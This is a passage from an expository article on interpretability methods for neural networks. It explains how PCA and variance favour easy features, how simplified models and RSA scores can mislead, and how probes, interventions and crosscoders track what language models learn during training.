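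Much of the remaining gap arises because a network can build a nonlinear feature in several ways, and the feature's final value captures only part of the activity that goes into computing it. The smallest example is XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Here are two pairs of hidden units that can compute it:

| X, Y | XOR | Design 1: "either" unit, "both" unit | Design 2: "only X" unit, "only Y" unit |
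|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

The output is the first unit minus the second in design 1, and their sum in design 2. In both designs the value of XOR explains only a third of the variance, even though the units do nothing except compute XOR. The other two-thirds comes from differences between inputs with the same answer, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1) in design 1.

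To allow for this, the team ran the regression on every possible combination of the hard feature's inputs instead of on its final value. In the XOR example, that raises the explained share from a third to 100%. In the trained networks, this change did not close the gap in explained variance between the easy and hard features when they were trained together. It did close the gap when the hard feature was trained first, and in some cases the hard feature then explained slightly more variance than the easy one.

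Explained variance also depends on how often a feature occurs. Features present in 10% of the training data explained less variance than equally difficult features present in 50%. Part of this difference follows from how variance is calculated. If a feature's presence shifts the activity by a distance d, and the feature is present in a fraction p of inputs, its variance is d²p(1 − p). That is 0.09d² for the rare feature and 0.25d² for the common one, so the rare feature has about a third as much variance as the common one even if it shifts the activity equally far.

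Easy features don't always dominate, so a researcher can't correct for the bias by assuming that they do. With the Adam optimiser and a moderate amount of dropout, the hard feature explained slightly more variance than the easy one. Among image classifiers, colour, the easiest feature, explained the most variance in ordinary convolutional networks. Shape explained the most in ResNets, which have extra connections that skip over layers, even though they also learned colour first. But in a different task, with three objects in each image, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in ResNets.

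### How a late feature can go unnoticed

These results matter for studies of training because networks tend to learn hard features late in training. Suppose a layer's activity has a total variance of 95, of which the first component accounts for 50. The network then learns a new feature that adds a direction with variance 5. The first component's share falls from 53% to 50%, while accuracy on the new feature could rise from chance to 100%. On a plot of variance shares, this change would be easy to mistake for noise, so a nearly flat plot is weak evidence that the network learned nothing.

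The leading components can also change at the same time as a learning transition without representing the feature being learned. In the experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, the variance of the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. Someone who looked only at the first component could date the transition correctly but attribute it to the wrong feature.

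### Components that fail on unfamiliar inputs

Variance also depends on the inputs sampled. A direction that the network uses only for unusual inputs has little variance in a sample of ordinary ones, so a few components can reproduce the network's behaviour on ordinary inputs but fail on unusual ones.

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, studied small transformers that predicted closing brackets in sequences with 20 types of bracket, nested up to 10 deep. An attention head compares each position's query with the keys of other positions, and the matches determine where that position reads from. The head in the second layer learned to find the most recent bracket still open. They collected its keys and queries on 1,000 training sequences and found their leading directions with a singular value decomposition, which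 amounts to PCA without centring. They then ran the transformer with the keys and queries reduced to those directions.

A simplified version of the transformer that kept only four directions reproduced nearly all of the original's predictions on bracket patterns that had appeared in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified version often disagreed with it. With eight directions, the simplified version also did badly on some sequences nested 11 or 12 deep that the original handled correctly. One of the leading directions separated odd depths from even ones. Friedman and colleagues suggest that such coarse distinctions are enough for familiar patterns, but that new ones require finer distinctions that the simplification removes.

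A similar gap appeared in transformers trained to predict the next character of Java code. With one attention head reduced to 16 directions, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of predictions in Java for words that had appeared earlier in the code, but on as few as 61% in other programming languages. The head appeared to be an induction head, which copies from earlier text, so the low-dimensional version understated how well this copying works on new data. However, more deeply nested Java code produced no such gap, so unfamiliar inputs don't always expose a difference.

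A simplification can also make a network look better than it is. Forcing the bracket head to attend to a single position instead of spreading its attention made the transformer slightly more accurate on deep nesting.

The failures may have occurred because the team fitted the directions only to training sequences, or because the features needed for harder cases have little variance even when present. The experiments with easy and hard features make the second explanation plausible, but they used different networks and tasks. In either case, a researcher who believes that a few components contain the mechanism can test this by running the network on those components alone, with inputs unlike those used to find them.

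### The same function with different representations

Two networks can compute the same function but distribute variance differently across their units. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input. But if the layer has 100 independent units with equal variance before this change, that unit's share of the variance rises from 1% to about 50%.

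Braun and colleagues applied this change to a digit classifier, along with others such as duplicating units and halving the outgoing weights of both copies. These changes could make the similarities between hidden representations unrelated to the task without changing the network's outputs. They also moved the weights of linear networks in small random steps among settings that solve a task perfectly. The outputs stayed the same while the hidden activity drifted, and a linear decoder fitted at the start soon stopped working.

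RSA scores for pairs of these drifting networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the two networks computed the same function. The scores stayed constant when both networks were restricted to solutions that kept their weights, or their hidden activity and output weights, as small as possible. How well one network's activity predicted another's also depended more on the type of solution than on whether the two computed the same function. A similarity score is therefore better evidence about function when something, such as pressure towards small weights, limits the solutions a network can reach.

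The network's function can also change while the recorded layer stays the same. If the loss drops but PCA on layer 6 shows no change, layer 7 may have changed instead.

Similarity scores can mislead even when nobody has altered the trained networks. Lampinen and colleagues describe RSA comparisons in which networks trained on both an easy and a hard feature looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy one, and very different from those trained only on the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features were more similar to networks trained on easier features of the same inputs than to other networks trained on the same hard features, even though the networks trained on easier features could not have solved the hard tasks.

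The two XOR designs both compute the function perfectly, but the RSA score between them is −0.79 with ordinary distances. In design 1, (0, 1) and (1, 0) produce identical activity, and (0, 0) and (1, 1) are the farthest apart. In design 2, (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce identical activity, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the farthest apart.

Conversely, similar geometry can be compatible with different computations, as in the debate over the clock and pizza algorithms.

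Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of how much a system's representations can differ from the computation it performs. This form of cryptography lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. A simplified scheme that handles only addition shows the principle. It encrypts 3 and 4 by adding secret random numbers, say 58 and 71, and keeping the last two digits of each result, which gives 61 and 75. These add up to 136, which is cut to 36. Subtracting the sum of the secret numbers, 129, which is cut to 29, gives 7, the correct answer.

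Fully homomorphic encryption schemes can perform any sequence of additions and multiplications on encrypted numbers. If every encryption uses new random numbers, the encrypted values look random, and PCA on them would reveal nothing about the original numbers. So a system can compute reliably without representing its variables in any form that a simple method can read. But we can't infer much from this about how likely a trained network is to work the same way. These schemes are too slow for many practical uses, and ordinary training has no obvious reason to hide information.

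### Why representations are still informative

It is debatable whether the extra variance of easy features should count as a bias, since linear and nonlinear features require different computations. But the difference in variance has practical effects. Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the networks' hidden activity, using labels that the easy and hard features predicted equally well. When both features were highly predictive, the classifiers relied more on the easy one. Variance is therefore worth measuring because it can influence what a system learns next.

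The misleading RSA scores are also partly accurate. Networks trained on both features looked like the easy-only networks partly because both kinds of network compute the easy feature. In the 2025 article, Lampinen and colleagues accept these points. They object to inferring that a feature matters little because it has little variance. That inference fails whether or not one calls the difference in variance a bias.

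Giving every direction equal weight would not solve the problem, because it would amplify the irrelevant directions. The network has only two outputs, so at most two dimensions of its last hidden layer can directly affect its answers.

They favour a stricter standard for saying that activity represents a feature. A researcher should be able to decode the feature from the activity, and changing that activity should change the network's behaviour in the expected way. Both the easy and hard features meet this standard. The team calculated how the activity differed when a feature was present and absent, then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. This flipped the network's answer about that feature on every test input without affecting its answers about the other feature, except when they pushed extremely far along the hard feature's direction. The hard feature needed a smaller push,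 as expected from its lower variance.

### Probing for a named feature

A probe is a simple classifier or regression that predicts a chosen feature from a layer's activity. It can show whether information about that feature is available in the layer, even if it accounts for little of the variance. In the network with two features, a linear probe would detect the hard feature even though a plot of the first two components does not show it.

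A successful probe does not show that the network learned the feature. Lampinen and colleagues could read the easy feature from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. In language models, a probe for parts of speech can also score well by memorising each word's usual label. Researchers therefore train a second probe on a control task, in which words are given random labels, and subtract its score from the first probe's.

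In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) ran such probes for 12 linguistic features at 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They also probed the smaller model to test whether its activity before a verb indicates if the verb should be singular or plural. This probe's score, after subtracting the control, rose fastest around step 300, while the model's own accuracy at choosing grammatical sentences rose fastest around step 1,400. The information was therefore available well before the model improved most at using it correctly.

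The models' predictions came closest to the plain frequencies of tokens at step 128 or 256 and then moved away, but probes could still decode token frequency from the activity later in training. A high probe score therefore does not show how much a feature influences the output.

To find out when training acts on a feature, Wang and colleagues measured how sensitive the loss is to changes along the directions that a probe uses. They calculated

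log₂(π / (k/d))

where π is the share of the squared loss gradient that lies in those directions, k is their number and d is the number of dimensions in the layer. A random set of k directions would have a share of about k/d. If 10 of 1,000 directions contain 8% of the squared gradient, the value is log₂ 8 = 3. Subtracting the same measure for the control probe gives what they call Concept Energy.

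This measure can detect directions that PCA ranks low. In the earlier example with output weights of 1 and 3, the hard feature has a ninth of the easy feature's variance, but its squared gradient is nine times as large when the errors on the two outputs are equal.

Concept Energy reached its first peak before the steepest rise in the probe's score for 11 of the 12 features in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. But the order depends on how each feature is dated. When the team used the point at which half of a feature's total Concept Energy had accumulated, Concept Energy came first for only 4 of the 12 in each model. The team also warns against treating Concept Energy as evidence that the model uses a feature.

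### Removing or replacing activity

To find out whether a network uses a direction, a researcher has to change the activity along it. Ablation removes the activity, and patching replaces it with the activity from another input. Suppose a model is processing "The teachers near the desk", and a researcher patches in one direction's activity from "The teacher near the desk". If the model now gives "is" a higher probability than "are", its verb prediction depends on that direction. PCA cannot establish this because it uses no information about the output. Amnesic probing is a form of ablation that removes the directions a probe found and measures how much the model's performance changes.

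Interventions can also mislead. Suppose a network answers "yes" when u + v is positive, and that u and v are two copies of the same evidence, each equal to 2. The two variables contribute equally, but testing u alone can hide this. Setting u to 0 leaves the answer unchanged, which makes u look irrelevant, while setting it to −10 reverses the answer, which makes u seem to control the result alone. Trying several sizes of intervention, and changing u and v together as well as separately, would reveal that both contribute equally.

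Lampinen and colleagues also point out that researchers usually use PCA, regression or clustering to choose what to intervene on, so they never test features that those methods miss. They recommend describing the network's behaviour as fully as possible and checking which parts of it the known features explain. In their example, the easy feature explains none of the answers about the hard one, which shows that the set of known features is incomplete.

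### Tracking sparse features across checkpoints

Unlike probes, sparse autoencoders do not require a researcher to name the feature in advance. They describe each activity pattern as a combination of a few features from a learned dictionary, which can contain many more features than the layer has units. PCA, by contrast, can find at most one component per unit and requires its components to be perpendicular.

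Comparing features over training requires matching them across checkpoints. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) trains a separate autoencoder at each checkpoint and pairs features that respond to the same inputs. A pair counts as one continuing feature if its similarity is at least 0.5, and unpaired features count as born or dead, so a feature that changes quickly between two checkpoints could look like one death and one birth.

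A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one dictionary for all checkpoints together. If a_θ(x) is the activity at checkpoint θ for input x, the crosscoder computes

f(x) = σ(Σ_θ E_θ a_θ(x) + b), â_θ(x) = D_θ f(x) + c_θ

The list f(x) gives the activity of each feature and is shared by all checkpoints. The encoders E_θ and decoders D_θ are specific to each checkpoint, b and c_θ are constants, and σ is a function that leaves most features at zero. Training rewards accurate reconstructions â_θ and penalises active features in proportion to the length of their decoder columns. If a feature does not contribute to the reconstruction at some checkpoint, the penalty shrinks its decoder column for that checkpoint towards zero. The column's length over training therefore shows when the feature formed and whether it lasted.

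In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on a middle layer of two Pythia models at 32 checkpoints. Some features existed in the untrained networks and slowly faded. Most others began to form around step 1,000, some abruptly and some gradually. Features that respond to the previous token appeared at about steps 1,000 to 5,000, while induction features appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. More complex features tended to peak later, but the correlation was modest (0.31, for 100 features whose complexity a language model rated).

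Most features changed direction sharply around step 1,000, ending up almost perpendicular to their earlier directions. PCA with axes fixed from the final network would miss much of the earlier activity.

Ge and colleagues then tested which features mattered for three simple tasks, including subject–verb agreement. Removing a few tens of features was enough to disrupt performance, and a few tens alone were enough to restore it. On one version of the agreement task, different features made the largest contribution at different points in training, so how the model solved the task was changing.

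Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, measured such changes directly. For each feature and checkpoint, they estimated how much removing the feature would reduce the model's preference for the correct verb. They then divided the size of each effect by the sum over three checkpoints. Some results for a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, after training on 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens, were:

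| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word fragment "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The model's accuracy was above 90% by 4 billion tokens and then stayed level, but new features kept becoming important. A benchmark score could not have shown this. PCA could have shown that the activity was changing, but not which changes affected the choice of verb.

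These shares omit the size and sign of each effect. A feature with a tiny effect at one checkpoint and none elsewhere still gets a share of 1.00, and a feature that helps at one checkpoint and hurts at another appears to play the same role at both. The effects are also gradient-based estimates, which Bayazit and colleagues acknowledge do not guarantee a causal relationship.

Crosscoders partly share this problem with variance. They are trained to minimise squared reconstruction error, which favours high-variance features, as Lampinen and colleagues note about sparse autoencoders. The crosscoders that Ge and colleagues trained explained at most about 90% of the variance. The remaining 10% is twice the share that the hard feature occupied in the two-feature network, so a crosscoder could miss a feature of that size.

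One check is to replace a model's activity with the reconstruction and measure the model's loss. When Bayazit and colleagues did this, the loss mostly rose by less than 0.2, but it rose by about 0.35 when the checkpoints were far apart in training. A feature that matters for only a few tokens could disappear even when the average loss rises only slightly.
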